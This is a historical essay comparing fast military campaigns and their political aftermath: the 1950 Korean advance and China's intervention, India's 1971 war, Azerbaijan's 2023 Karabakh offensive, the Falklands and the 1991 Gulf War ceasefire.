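In public, officials described a slower process. Truman told a press conference that the UN would have to act first on crossing the parallel. Informants in Washington said much the same about occupying the north, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *U.N. Forces May Go Beyond the 38th Parallel* (1950).

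Diplomacy should have accompanied the advance but fell behind it. Before the UN forces took the offensive, officials had considered offering settlement terms through an Indian diplomat. In *New Démarche to Bajpai*, Dean Rusk (1950), the assistant secretary for the Far East, saw merit in the idea but thought it premature and advised keeping it "on ice". In *Suggested Political Actions To Be Taken in the Event U.N. Troops Move*, dated 26 September, the State Department planner Hooker (1950) proposed reassuring Moscow and Beijing before any troops crossed into North Korea. He suggested a neutral Korea under a treaty that China would join, with no American troops in the force that stayed behind. He thought it imprudent, if not provocative, to go north without such assurances. Someone wrote "Not considered by Staff" on the paper.

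MacArthur broadcast a demand for surrender on 1 October and got no answer. A South Korean division crossed the parallel on the east coast the same day. The UN debated the matter as these troops advanced. Because the Soviet Union could veto a resolution in the Security Council, American diplomats took theirs to the General Assembly, which passed it on 7 October. According to Korean War Online's *The Invasion of North Korea*, the Assembly recommended "all appropriate steps" to ensure stability throughout Korea, and elections for a unified government. It did not explicitly order or authorise the conquest of the north. The Joint Chiefs had already told MacArthur that the American government interpreted the resolution as support for entering the north.

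The change in the war's aim is hard to date exactly. The UN had wanted a united Korea since 1947, but by peaceful means. NSC 81/1 made a military advance conditional and postponed the political question, and the directive of 27 September ordered the destruction of the North Korean army. By 7 October, a unified Korea was the declared goal of a war already being fought in the north. American aims also shifted during the 2026 war with Iran.

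### China's warning

Reports that China might fight had been arriving since September. On 29 September, the American ambassador in Moscow passed on two of them, from Indian and Dutch diplomats. According to the Indian report, Chinese leaders believed that American troops in North Korea would go on to attack China and restore Chiang Kai-shek, whom the Communists had defeated the year before. Kirk (1950), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*, thought this was probably a bluff but still advised prudence. He reasoned that if China had wanted to intervene, it would have done so when the UN force was barely holding Pusan.

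On 3 October China's premier, Zhou Enlai, called in the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. The United States did not recognise the Communist government, so messages had to go through third countries. According to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou told him that China would not stand by if American troops crossed the parallel. Zhou also wanted an immediate ceasefire, the withdrawal of foreign troops and talks among the countries concerned. Panikkar replied that the Americans might cross within 12 hours, while his government would need 18 to receive his telegram and act on it, so any peace plan might come too late. Zhou answered that this was the Americans' affair.

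Panikkar was wrong about the 12 hours. Walker's American divisions were short of food, fuel and ammunition, and did not begin crossing into North Korea until about a week into October, so officials in Washington had several days to consider the warning. On 5 October, Webb (1950) relayed it to American missions abroad in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* and asked what they knew. This version of the threat was more explicit than the Chinese transcript. China would send troops if Americans crossed, but not if only South Koreans did.

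Most officials discounted the warning. They distrusted Panikkar, whom they considered pro-Communist and who had reported days earlier that China would stay out. China had not acted on its earlier threats, and officials assumed that a government serious about attacking would not announce it. A UN committee was also due to vote on the Korean resolution on 4 October, so Truman suspected blackmail. MacArthur's intelligence staff believed that between nine and eighteen Chinese divisions were massing at the border crossings, but they too considered the threat "diplomatic blackmail".

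Zhou's threat to oppose the advance arguably met one of the conditions for not going north. The Joint Chiefs instead loosened the rule on 9 October, telling MacArthur that if major Chinese units appeared anywhere in Korea without warning, he should keep fighting as long as he judged he had a reasonable chance of success. Less than a month earlier, Truman had approved a policy that treated Chinese entry as a reason to stay south of the parallel.

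It is unclear whether a halt would have kept China out of the war. In a reply to Stalin published by the Wilson Center (1950), which reached Moscow on 3 October, Mao Zedong wrote that China had planned to send several divisions once the enemy advanced north of the parallel, but that he now feared "extremely serious consequences" and was hesitating. An account on commonprogram.science (1950) describes a divided Politburo, which came round after General Peng Dehuai spoke for intervention. Mao had told Peng that American troops were advancing north of the parallel and that China should move quickly to gain the initiative. Only South Koreans had crossed in force by then, but the speed of the advance had put Mao in a hurry as well. On 13 October, he confirmed that China would go in even without Soviet air support (Mao, 1950, *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai*).

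This suggests that an announced halt in the first days of October would have had a fair chance of strengthening the Chinese leaders who had doubts about intervening. It might still have failed, because South Korean troops were already across the 38th parallel, Stalin was pressing Mao to act, and most of the Chinese troops who entered first had been near the border since July.

### To the Yalu and back

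The mood in Washington had changed by mid-October. Earlier in the war the civilian heads of the three armed services, Pace, Kimball and Finletter (1950), had asked the NSC to plan for a stalemate, but the council cancelled the project on 12 October. On 15 October Truman met MacArthur on Wake Island, where MacArthur told him there was very little chance of Chinese intervention. *Substance of Statements Made at Wake Island Conference on 15 October 1950* (Bradley, 1950) records them discussing the rehabilitation of the north as though they had won. In a statement published by the Truman Library (1950), Truman said that "complete unanimity" had let them finish the talks rapidly so that MacArthur could get back, as he wished.

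The Army history on Korean War Online estimates that some 80,000 Chinese troops crossed the Yalu between 14 October and 1 November. The Americans did not notice at first. On 24 October MacArthur ordered his commanders to advance as fast as possible and lifted the limit on non-Korean troops near the border. Korean War Online notes that this order conflicted with the directive of 27 September. The Joint Chiefs asked him about it but did not make him reverse it.

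Chinese troops attacked in late October, then broke contact in early November for almost three weeks. On 17 November policy planners at the State Department (1950) observed that China had reacted neither at the 38th parallel nor at the narrow neck of the peninsula further north, a natural place to defend. Four days later Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Marshall and the Joint Chiefs met at the Pentagon. According to the Truman Library's *Situation in Korea* (1950), Marshall's deputy reported hearing nothing from MacArthur to suggest that he could not accomplish his mission. Holmes (1950) reported in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Holmes) to the Secretary of State* that a British envoy in Beijing suggested a demilitarised zone in North Korea on 22 November, but only as his "personal view".

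MacArthur began what he expected to be his final offensive on 24 November. The Chinese struck the next night and scattered the South Korean corps on the Eighth Army's right, and the whole UN force was soon retreating. The advance had passed what Clausewitz called the culminating point of victory, though nobody in command seems to have recognised it in time. Seoul fell again in January 1951.

### Was speed to blame?

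MacArthur had written permission from his own government to cross the parallel, and Marshall had encouraged him to use it. A common explanation still blames him, and the Marshall Foundation (2017) holds that his drive to destroy the North Koreans exceeded his UN mandate. The case for insubordination is much stronger for his order of 24 October, which spread his troops out near the Yalu and made the defeat worse. But that order cannot explain why China intervened, because Chinese troops were already in Korea, or why the aim changed in September and early October.

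Others blame faulty intelligence. Analysts were roughly right that Chinese troops were gathering but misjudged what the troops would do. Speed may have contributed, because officials had only a few days between Zhou's warning and the American crossing. But they had weeks after the first Chinese attacks and still kept the same assumption, so lack of time is a weak excuse for the error.

Truman also faced domestic pressure to advance into the North. Allison and Emmerson had reported a growing public wish for a "final" settlement, although they expected strong pressure for peace if the North Koreans withdrew. Congressional elections were due in November, and Republicans were already blaming Truman for the Communist victory in China. He would have found it hard to justify halting in front of a beaten army. Speed could have mattered more in this explanation than in the others, because the sudden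 victory made restraint look like a wasted chance.

The documents best support a fourth explanation, that officials had decided before the Inchon landing to cross the parallel. They agreed to it in principle on 25 August, and Truman approved the policy four days before the landing. A slower advance would probably have had the same permission to cross. But officials had approved only a conditional operation against the North Korean army. They put off deciding whether to unify the country by force, and never properly returned to the question. The conditions required slow work, such as consulting allies, offering terms and finding out what China would tolerate, and the advancing army reached the parallel before much of it was done.

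Still, officials had had all summer to prepare terms, and Rusk set the terms aside while the front was barely moving. Speed seems to have mattered more by making officials confident than by depriving them of time. This interpretation is supported by the way American aims, which had grown while the army was winning, shrank after its defeat. In February 1951, according to Korean War Online, Acheson asked Marshall to consider limiting any second advance over the parallel. A directive issued later that year, which the State Department published, reduced the minimum aim to an armistice and a border no further south than the parallel.

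### The line in 1950 and in 1953

At the end of September 1950, UN troops controlled almost all of South Korea. The armistice line of July 1953 runs close to the 38th parallel, the prewar border. It lies south of the parallel in the west, where the South lost Kaesong, and north of it in the centre and east, where the South gained somewhat more land than it had lost. Most American deaths in Korea occurred in the 33 months between those dates.

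That comparison is a little unfair to the people who decided to advance. They could have had the line in October 1950, but nobody had offered them a settlement to go with it. North Korea had ignored the call to surrender, and many of its soldiers had escaped through the eastern mountains. Zhou wanted foreign troops out of Korea, which would have left the South exposed to another attack. The NSC staff had warned of this problem, a stalemate that would keep UN forces in Korea indefinitely, though American troops ended up staying despite the advance.

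The war was a strategic success in its original aim, since South Korea survived and its border has held for more than seventy years. The larger aim of October 1950 failed, and it accounts for much of the war's losses. By November 1953 American officials were preparing for the possibility that Rhee would pursue it alone. Under the State Department's *U.S. Courses of Action in Korea in the Absence of an Acceptable* (1953), they would tell him that American forces would not help if he attacked the north.

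## India in 1971 and Azerbaijan in 2023

In December 1971 the Indian army defeated Pakistan's forces in East Pakistan in thirteen days, and the territory became independent as Bangladesh. In September 2023 Azerbaijan took control of Nagorno-Karabakh in about one day. Both governments got what they had fought for and kept it, so these campaigns are the best evidence that tactical speed can bring strategic success. India and Azerbaijan had done most of their diplomacy before they attacked, whereas American officials in Korea had left much of theirs undone when their army reached the 38th parallel.

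### India's eight months of preparation

Pakistan then had two parts, with India between them. The Awami League, a party based among the Bengalis of the east, won a majority in the national election of December 1970, but the military ruler, General Yahya Khan, did not let it form a government. On 25 March 1971 his army began a violent crackdown in the east, and refugees poured into India. Cheema (2021), in *India's Politico-Military Strategy for the 1971 India–Pakistan War*, puts their number at 7.23 million by the end of July and about 10 million by mid-December.

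Many Indians wanted to intervene at once. K. Subrahmanyam, a strategic analyst, argued that India had a chance to break up Pakistan that would never come again. The army chief, General Sam Manekshaw, advised against it because the monsoon was coming, China might attack in the north, and the army needed months to build up supplies. The Indian Defence Review adds that most countries would have refused to recognise a Bangladesh that India had created without a clear justification. Popular accounts give Manekshaw most of the credit for the delay. Cheema, a retired Indian general, thinks these accounts overrate the military reasons, because Prime Minister Indira Gandhi also feared isolation. India could hardly dismiss Pakistan's claim that the crisis in East Pakistan was an internal matter while it said the same about Kashmir.

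Gandhi settled the political aim early. She told parliament on 24 May that Pakistan could not solve its problems at India's expense and on Indian soil. The refugees had to go home, and since most of them were Hindus who had fled the army, they would probably return only under a different government. India therefore wanted power in the east to pass to the Awami League. It first sent ministers and diplomats around the world to ask other governments to press Pakistan. It also trained and armed Bengali guerrillas, the Mukti Bahini.

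On 9 August India signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union. Each promised to consult the other if either came under attack or threat, and to give no help to a third country fighting the other. The treaty's greatest value to India was the prospect of a Soviet veto in the UN Security Council. India also had less reason to worry about China. By July, according to Cheema, the Indian government had copies of letters in which Chinese leaders told Pakistan that their army would not intervene.

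By the end of August the government was leaning towards war. Cheema estimates that the refugees cost India 5.25 billion rupees, of which foreign aid covered less than a quarter, while the war cost about 5 billion. The planners chose late November or early December, when snow would block the passes from China. The drawback was that the UN General Assembly would be in session, but they counted on the Soviet veto to delay any Security Council action.

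India also wanted Pakistan to strike first. Indian troops had been taking up positions inside East Pakistan since 21 November, and Gandhi had approved a full offensive for 4 December. Pakistan bombed Indian airfields on the evening of 3 December. D. P. Dhar, one of Gandhi's advisers, said that "the fool has done exactly what one had expected". The war is usually said to have lasted thirteen days, counting from those raids, but *Editorial Note*, from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, dates the Indian invasion to 22 November.

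### The race against a ceasefire

India's planners assumed they had three weeks at most, because international pressure had cut short their war with Pakistan in 1965. The air force chief, P. C. Lal, recalled that commanders in the east were to pursue limited objectives but "go about achieving them as rapidly as possible", according to an account of the campaign on Weapons and Warfare.

Within two days, the United States asked the Security Council for a ceasefire and a withdrawal of troops. Eleven of the fifteen members voted in favour, but the Soviet Union vetoed the proposal (The Daily Star, *Russia vetoes troop-pullback proposal*, 1971). The following night, it vetoed a similar draft from eight other countries. Britain and France abstained both times, according to the New Zealand press report *Security Council fails to agree on cease-fire* (Papers Past). The General Assembly then called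 for a ceasefire and withdrawal by 104 votes to 11. The Assembly's resolutions are not binding, so India could keep fighting, but even friends such as Yugoslavia and Egypt had not supported India.

The Indian army had eleven divisions in the east against Pakistan's four, and the air force had 160 combat aircraft there against 19. By 7 December India controlled the air. On the ground, some Indian commanders lost days attacking well-prepared positions. But Lieutenant General Sagat Singh, advancing from the east, went around such positions and reached the Meghna, one of the three great rivers protecting Dhaka, the capital. Helicopters and river craft had carried almost a division across it by 12 December.

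By then the Soviet Union, India's main supporter, was losing patience. Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet first deputy foreign minister, had arrived in India that day. According to an Indian official's report of his talks in the CIA's *Central Intelligence Agency Information Cable TDCS–315/07612–71* (1971), Kuznetsov complained that India had not finished within the ten days it had mentioned before the war. He said the Soviet Union would keep using its veto for now, but that its position became harder to defend the longer the fighting lasted. The cable relies on one informant, but it is consistent with what both governments were doing. The Soviet Union cast a third veto on 13 December. Its support gave India extra days, in which India had to finish the war.

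The United States may have unintentionally sped up India's campaign. President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger sent a naval force led by the aircraft carrier *Enterprise* towards the Bay of Bengal, partly because they believed India would attack West Pakistan next. Counterpoint's *Capturing Dhaka in the Bangladesh war was a last-minute decision* (2022) summarises the historian Srinath Raghavan's view that the Soviet Union then pressed India to speed up, and that Britain and France also urged it to finish quickly.

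On 15 December the Security Council took up a Polish draft that proposed a ceasefire, a withdrawal, and a transfer of power in the east to the representatives elected in 1970. The terms were close to what India had wanted since May, but Cheema argues that accepting them before Dhaka fell would have deprived India of the Pakistani surrender and of much of its ability to ensure that Bangladesh became independent. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, speaking for Pakistan, helped India by tearing up a copy and walking out, so India never had to choose whether to accept the draft. Cheema suspects that Bhutto wanted the army humiliated so that he could take over from it, and he did become president on 20 December.

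On 16 December, Major General J. F. R. Jacob, chief of staff of India's Eastern Command, flew into Dhaka at noon with a draft surrender document. In a 1996 interview, notes of which are kept at SOAS in London, he recalled that the Pakistani generals objected to it and then said nothing when he asked whether they accepted. General A. A. K. Niazi, the Pakistani commander in the east, signed that evening, and India took about 93,000 prisoners. Pakistan's president was safe in the west and could approve the surrender of a distant army without losing the rest of his country, whereas France in 1870 lost its emperor and its main field army together.

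### Was Dhaka an objective from the start?

Jacob said for the rest of his life that he had planned from the beginning to take Dhaka. By his account, he began stocking supplies in Tripura, on East Pakistan's eastern border, in May, and sent army headquarters a plan with Dhaka as a principal objective. When Manekshaw and his director of military operations, K. K. Singh, visited in August, they disagreed with him. Singh thought the army too conventional to cross a major river under fire and take the city in the time available. Manekshaw expected Dhaka to fall by itself once India held the ports of Khulna and Chittagong. Jacob called the city the "geopolitical heart" of East Pakistan, but Manekshaw overruled him.

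Others credit headquarters. An article in the Indian Defence Review says that Eastern Command based its instructions on headquarters' directions and that many people in lesser posts later claimed to have shaped the plan. Cheema's article lists the capture of Dhaka by "any formation" once the enemy was beaten as one of the plan's tasks, but later says the city was not even a contingency task.

Evidence from the time suggests that India's plan was limited. In October the stated aim was to help the Mukti Bahini liberate "a part of Bangladesh" where the refugees could live under their own government. On 9 December Gandhi's office drew up a paper on India's objectives that still did not mention taking Dhaka. The commander of a brigade that ended the war close to the city said he had never heard Dhaka named as an objective. Jacob probably did argue for taking Dhaka in August, but the army went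 there mainly because Sagat Singh had found a way across the Meghna and Pakistani resistance was collapsing. Manekshaw's forecast was wrong too, since neither port fell before the surrender.

Pakistan's generals expected India to seize a strip of land near the border and install a Bangladeshi government there, so they moved troops forward and left Dhaka thinly defended. Cheema attributes this to Indian deception. But if India's plan really was limited, the generals had judged it correctly, and acting on that judgment opened the way to Dhaka.

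India's military objective therefore grew during the fighting, as the American one had in Korea, but its political aim barely changed. Gandhi had wanted an Awami League government in the east since the spring, and capturing Dhaka was a more complete way to get one. It also brought Indian troops no closer to China. On the western front, where more success could have tempted her into a larger war, she announced a ceasefire as soon as Niazi surrendered, although some politicians wanted to keep fighting.

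Most of the refugees went home within months, and Indian troops left Bangladesh in March 1972. Pakistan recognised Bangladesh in 1974, and the country is still independent. India did not get a lasting peace with Pakistan. Cheema regrets that India did not use its prisoners and captured land to force a settlement over Kashmir when the two countries negotiated at Shimla in July 1972. India's terms were mild, like those that led to Bismarck's alliance with Austria, but they were followed in the late 1980s by a Pakistani-backed insurgency in Kashmir. However, India had not gone to war over Kashmir, and the war was a success by the aims of May 1971.

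### Azerbaijan's one-day offensive

Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region that other countries recognise as part of Azerbaijan, but until 2023 nearly all its inhabitants were Armenians. Armenian forces won a war over it in 1994 and also occupied seven surrounding districts. The Karabakh Armenians declared a republic that no UN member recognised, not even Armenia.

Azerbaijan spent oil money on a better army and attacked in September 2020. Cheterian (2026), in *The 44-Day War*, treats the conflict as a major war between two modern regular armies. Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy Armenian armour and artillery, then took the town of Shusha, above Karabakh's capital. Russia brokered a truce that November. Azerbaijan recovered the surrounding districts and kept the part of Karabakh it had captured. About 2,000 Russian peacekeepers moved in to protect the rest of Karabakh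 and the Lachin road, its only link to Armenia.

The Karabakh Armenians then lost their outside support. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia had less attention and fewer troops to spare, and it needed good relations with Azerbaijan and Turkey. In December 2022 Azerbaijanis who called themselves environmental activists blocked the Lachin road. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ordered Azerbaijan in February 2023 to ensure free movement along the road, but Azerbaijan set up a checkpoint in April and stopped nearly all traffic from June. Food, fuel and medicine ran short. In May Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, said Armenia was ready to recognise Karabakh as part of Azerbaijan if the Armenians there received security guarantees. His statement made it hard for Armenia to fight for the region again.

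Azerbaijan attacked Nagorno-Karabakh on 19 September 2023 with artillery, drones and ground troops, in what it called an anti-terrorist operation. Armenia sent no soldiers, and the Russian peacekeepers did not try to stop the attack. By 1 p.m. the next day, the Karabakh leaders had accepted a ceasefire under which their forces would disarm and disband. About 200 people had died on each side. Over the following days, more than 100,000 Armenians, almost the whole remaining population, fled to Armenia. Their leaders signed a decree that would dissolve the republic at the end of the year.

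Azerbaijan's victory in 2023 owed more to the war of 2020 and the blockade than to the speed of its attack. Five days before the attack, an American official had told the Senate that the United States would not tolerate the ethnic cleansing of Karabakh. The offensive lasted one day, which was certainly too short for the United States to act on that warning. But foreign governments had already failed for nine months to get the road reopened, and they probably would not have stopped a two-week offensive either. Speed did save soldiers' lives, and it may have spared Azerbaijan some sanctions. Air University (2026), the US Air Force's centre for military education, makes a similar point about the Karabakh wars, that political decisions, military investment and alliances shape a conflict long before combat.

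Peace has taken much longer than the offensive. Armenia and Azerbaijan agreed on the text of a treaty in March 2025, and their foreign ministers initialled it in Washington that August. The two countries also agreed on a transit route across southern Armenia to Nakhchivan, a part of Azerbaijan cut off from the rest. Azerbaijan then let grain for Armenia cross its territory and began selling it fuel. But Azerbaijan would not sign the treaty until Armenia changed its constitution, which refers to a 1990 declaration that invokes union with Karabakh. At the start of 2026 the treaty was still unsigned, and Pashinyan's government planned a referendum on a new constitution after the parliamentary election due that June. Azerbaijan's hold on Karabakh does not depend on the treaty, because no Armenian force is left there to contest it.

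### The logic of the fait accompli

Whether a fait accompli holds depends on what the defender expects to gain and lose by fighting. Suppose the lost territory is worth *V* to the defender, including the damage to its reputation if it does nothing. If the defender has a chance *p* of retaking the territory and expects losses of *c* from fighting, then on this simple view it will fight if *pV* is greater than *c*. The attacker can lower *V* by taking something small, lower *p* by digging in before the defender arrives, and raise *c* by threatening a wider war. Speed helps most with lowering *p*. But the attacker has to guess all three values and may misjudge them, especially *V*.

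*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) uses data on how often states try to seize territory. It found that before 1945, states that wanted land often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas. Since then, they have more often seized a small region and tried to avoid war. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where the defender is less likely to fight. Attempts to conquer whole countries have become rare, but attempts to take parts of them have remained much more common than earlier researchers thought. Altman concludes that states have become more reluctant to risk war, and that a norm against changing borders explains much less of the decline in conquest than those researchers believed.

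Altman's latest book extends the data to 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. In describing the book, the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) notes that miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945. Altman's 2017 article counted 112 seizures of territory since 1918 and only 13 cases in which a state gave up land because of a public threat, so states have gained land far more often by taking it than by demanding it. The count of seizures doesn't measure how often they succeeded, because a state can lose land after taking it.

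These figures give only indirect support for fast offensives like India's. War on the Rocks cautions that most of Altman's cases involve small islands, rugged and thinly populated land, or covert infiltration. East Pakistan had about 70 million people and four defending divisions. Karabakh was small, but it had both a garrison and a population determined not to live under Azerbaijani rule. India and Azerbaijan defeated the defending force and left nobody there who could reverse the result, rather than relying on the defender to accept the loss.

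### The Falklands in 1982

Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands looks like a good candidate for a fait accompli. The islands are about 500 kilometres from Argentina and 13,000 from Britain. Fewer than 2,000 people lived there, with a few dozen marines to defend them. Argentine troops landed on 2 April 1982 and controlled the capital, Stanley, within hours. They took care not to kill any marines, which should have made it easier for Britain to accept the loss.

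Argentina's military junta meant to leave a small garrison and negotiate from a stronger position. It had planned to act later in the year, but moved early after a quarrel over Argentine scrap-metal workers on the British island of South Georgia. Waiting would have let it benefit from the southern winter and from the naval cuts Britain had already announced. The first British ships sailed within three days of the invasion. The crowds celebrating in Buenos Aires then made it very hard for the junta to withdraw in exchange for talks.

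Argentina had also done little to prepare other governments. On 3 April the Security Council demanded an Argentine withdrawal. The Soviet Union, which had no treaty with Argentina, abstained instead of vetoing the resolution. The United States tried to mediate for most of April and then sided with Britain. British troops landed on the islands on 21 May, and the Argentine forces there surrendered on 14 June. The war killed 649 Argentines, 255 British servicemen and three islanders. The junta's leader, General Leopoldo Galtieri, lost power within days of the surrender.

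Galtieri faced protests at home before the landing, and his navy had long pressed for it. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the material or ethnic value of disputed land rarely explains why states seize it. More often, they think, the people responsible want others to see them do it, and many attempts begin with officers seeking to advance their careers. A seizure that starts this way is likely to come before the diplomacy that would protect it, since impressing an audience at home does not require an understanding with Moscow or Washington.

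Argentina's operation was as fast as Azerbaijan's, and its aim was at least as limited. All three attackers wanted something their troops could seize, whereas Napoleon in Moscow needed the tsar to agree to terms. This helped India and Azerbaijan, but it was not enough for Argentina, because Britain still had a navy, allies and time. India had cut off Pakistan's army in the east by sea and air, and the Karabakh Armenians had neither a usable road nor a protector. Before attacking, India and Azerbaijan had also either learned how outside powers would respond or secured the response they wanted, while Argentina relied on a guess.

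### Legality and human cost

Whether the winners were entitled to act is a separate question. India first told the Security Council that it was rescuing the people of East Bengal, then claimed self-defence and accused Pakistan of "refugee aggression". Most UN members rejected its case for crossing the border, though the philosopher Michael Walzer, whom Cheema quotes, later considered the war one of the better examples of humanitarian intervention. Azerbaijan was fighting inside its own recognised borders, so the ban on conquering other states does not clearly apply. The legal case against Azerbaijan concerns its treatment of the residents. Armenia accuses it of ethnic cleansing. Azerbaijan says the residents left by choice, but they left after months of blockade and then a bombardment. In November 2023 the International Court of Justice ordered Azerbaijan to let those who wished to return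 do so safely.

India's victory allowed about ten million people to go home, while almost everyone who lived in Karabakh left after Azerbaijan's. But the Pakistani army went on killing Bengalis while India prepared for war. Estimates of the dead vary enormously, and Bangladesh's official figure is three million. Raghavan has argued that a successful early intervention would have prevented much of the killing. Cheema replies that an unprepared army could have ended up in a stalemate and then a UN ceasefire, with Pakistan still in control. He may be right about April and May, but the case for waiting weakened as the army's preparations advanced. Part of the remaining delay was to let snow close the Himalayan passes against a Chinese attack that India already had reason to think unlikely.

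## Iraq in 1991 and 2003

India knew which government it wanted in Dhaka before its army crossed the border in 1971. The United States twice defeated Iraq quickly without having worked out who would govern it afterwards. In 1991 an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in a ground war of 100 hours and left Iraq's dictator, Saddam Hussein, in power. Twelve years of containment followed. In 2003 American and British troops overthrew him in three weeks, but an insurgency and then a civil war followed.

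### The hundred-hour war

Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990. *Planning and End State* (Schaill 1998), a US Army monograph, gives the coalition's stated aims as expelling Iraq, restoring Kuwait's government and securing Saudi Arabia and the Gulf. Bombing began on 17 January 1991 and the ground attack on 24 February. American armour drove more than 250 miles in four days, around the Iraqi defences. Iraq lost about 3,800 tanks by the US military's estimate, and the Americans lost fifteen in combat.

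On the afternoon of 27 February, the commander of the American Third Army told General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition's forces, that he needed another 24 hours to finish off the Republican Guard, Saddam's best troops. That evening Schwarzkopf told reporters in Riyadh that he would be glad to stop when ordered. Ninety minutes later General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, telephoned him from the White House. President George H. W. Bush wanted to stop as soon as possible, and Powell asked whether there was any military reason not to. Schwarzkopf asked his commanders and raised no objection.

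They first discussed stopping at five in the morning, Saudi time, but during the night the White House moved this to eight, which was midnight in Washington and exactly 100 hours after the ground attack began. Kurdistan 24's *Pulling Punches* quotes the war's historians Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor calling the timing "more a matter of public relations than anything else". But *The Hundred Hour War* (Smith, 2022) reproduces Powell's recollection that Schwarzkopf needed a few more hours of daylight to see the battlefield and tie up loose ends.

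The change caused a night of confusion. By 01:30 one of the two American corps, expecting a halt at 05:00, had stopped attacking and was guarding its own positions. Two hours later it received orders to attack until 08:00 and to take a road junction north of the border town of Safwan. Orders passed through nine levels of command, down to platoon leaders who had been on the move for four days. Nobody took the junction, although someone told the White House that American troops held it. When Schwarzkopf then chose Safwan for the ceasefire talks, Iraqi troops were there, and American officers spent 1 March getting them to leave, first by persuasion and finally by threats. The next day an American division met a retreating Iraqi column and destroyed more than 200 of its vehicles.

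George H.W. Bush had good reasons to stop the war in 1991. Kuwait was free, and Powell thought that more fighting would kill American and Iraqi teenagers for nothing. In the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Persian Gulf Answers for Ken Walsh*, Bush wrote that he had made sure the military agreed. A member of his team, speaking in The Washington Institute's *The Difficulties Encountered in the Gulf Crisis*, called the recommendation to stop unanimous and dismissed fighting on for another day or two. Schwarzkopf was less satisfied. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Escape* (2003) quotes him as saying that "our job was only half done", because the Republican Guard was still a fighting force.

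Much less thought went into the ceasefire's terms than its timing. Powell told Schwarzkopf during the night that Bush meant to make the Iraqis leave their equipment behind and walk north. Schwarzkopf's staff pointed out that nobody could enforce this, and Schwarzkopf predicted that Republican Guard tanks would drive across pontoon bridges. Washington accepted that. The coalition could have ordered Iraqi units to stay where they were and threatened to bomb any that moved, but it did not. For a permanent ceasefire, Bush publicly required Iraq to comply with the UN's resolutions, release its prisoners and reveal where it had laid mines, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Wednesday, February 27, 1991*. The CIA later estimated that almost half of the Republican Guard's major equipment had escaped.

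### Safwan and the helicopters

Schwarzkopf met the Iraqi generals in a tent at Safwan airfield, just inside Iraq, on 3 March. The transcript is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Cease-Fire Discussions with Iraqis at Safwan Airfield* (1996). He began by saying that he would keep to the military subjects Washington had already sent to Baghdad, such as prisoners and a line to separate the two armies. He told the Iraqis that he had no authority to pull his troops back "1 inch", but could withdraw them one kilometre from the line on his map if Iraq accepted it. The agenda did not cover how Saddam would treat his own people.

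It also did not deal with the coalition's best bargaining asset, the land its troops held, which was nearly a fifth of Iraq according to Jamieson (2015) in *The Victor*, an Air Force history of the talks. The Iraqi delegation's leader, Lieutenant General Sultan Hashim Ahmad, worried that the ceasefire line might become a new border. Schwarzkopf personally guaranteed him that every coalition soldier would leave as rapidly as possible once the two sides had signed a ceasefire, according to the U.S. Department of Defense transcript. The UN Security Council set harsher terms in April, including the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, and Iraq accepted them while coalition troops were still in the south. But nobody used the occupied land to protect Iraqis from their government.

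Ahmad then made a request that was not on the agenda. He said the bombing had cut roads and bridges, so officials sometimes needed to travel by helicopter. Schwarzkopf agreed that military helicopters could fly, but not fighters or bombers. Ahmad asked whether that included armed helicopters, and Schwarzkopf said yes, as long as they stayed away from coalition troops. At the end of the meeting, Schwarzkopf repeated the promise not to attack any helicopters inside Iraq.

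Schwarzkopf later complained that the Iraqis had "suckered" him by asking for transport flights and then sending gunships. Mylroie (1992), in *Iraq's Real Coup*, compared his complaint with the transcript and showed that he had not limited the Iraqis to transport flights. The British prime minister told Parliament the same thing in May 1991, according to Hansard (1991). Mylroie also wondered whether Schwarzkopf had hoped the helicopter crews would stage a coup, but had no direct evidence. A simpler explanation is that he was tired, pleased with how easily the talks were going, and thinking about the safety of his own troops.

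On the day before the talks, allied officials and refugees described near anarchy in Basra, the largest city in the south, as defeated soldiers arrived from Kuwait (the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Saturday, March 2, 1991*). Shia Muslims rose against Saddam across the south, and the Kurds followed in the north. In February Bush had urged Iraqis to "take matters into their own hands" and force Saddam out, but the United States gave the rebels no help. Saddam's forces killed an estimated 20,000 Shia and then attacked the Kurds, who fled into the mountains on the Turkish border.

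Schwarzkopf and Powell both thought the helicopters made little difference, because Saddam had the tanks and artillery of 24 divisions that had not fought in the war. They were probably right about the final outcome, though the gunships added to the killing. Schwarzkopf may have allowed the flights in haste, but Bush's government watched the effects for three weeks and did not withdraw the permission. At a second meeting on 17 March, the Americans refused a request to move Iraqi warplanes, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Military Warns Iraq to Keep Its Jets Grounded* reported. They also warned Iraq that helicopter attacks threatened allied troops. On 26 March, the White House announced that it would not shoot the helicopters down. Officials feared involvement in a civil war, and some hoped that the Iraqi army would remove Saddam itself once it had put down the rebels.

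### Was 1991 a success?

In 1991, Bush ended the war once the coalition had achieved its announced aims, as Bismarck had when he stopped outside Vienna. Kuwait recovered its government and has been independent ever since, and fewer than 150 Americans died in action. Overthrowing Saddam had never been a coalition goal. Saudi Arabia and Turkey did not want Shia or Kurdish rebels to win on their borders, and a collapse in Baghdad might have forced the Americans to stay for years.

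To achieve the third aim, a secure Gulf, the United States and its allies had to enforce sanctions, inspect weapons sites and patrol no-fly zones until 2003, with interruptions in the inspections. When Iraq defied the inspectors in 1998, according to Schaill, the Americans sent most of an infantry division, two carrier groups and over 300 aircraft to the region. The policy worked in the sense that Iraq did not invade a neighbour again, but it was a heavy commitment that nobody had planned in 1991.

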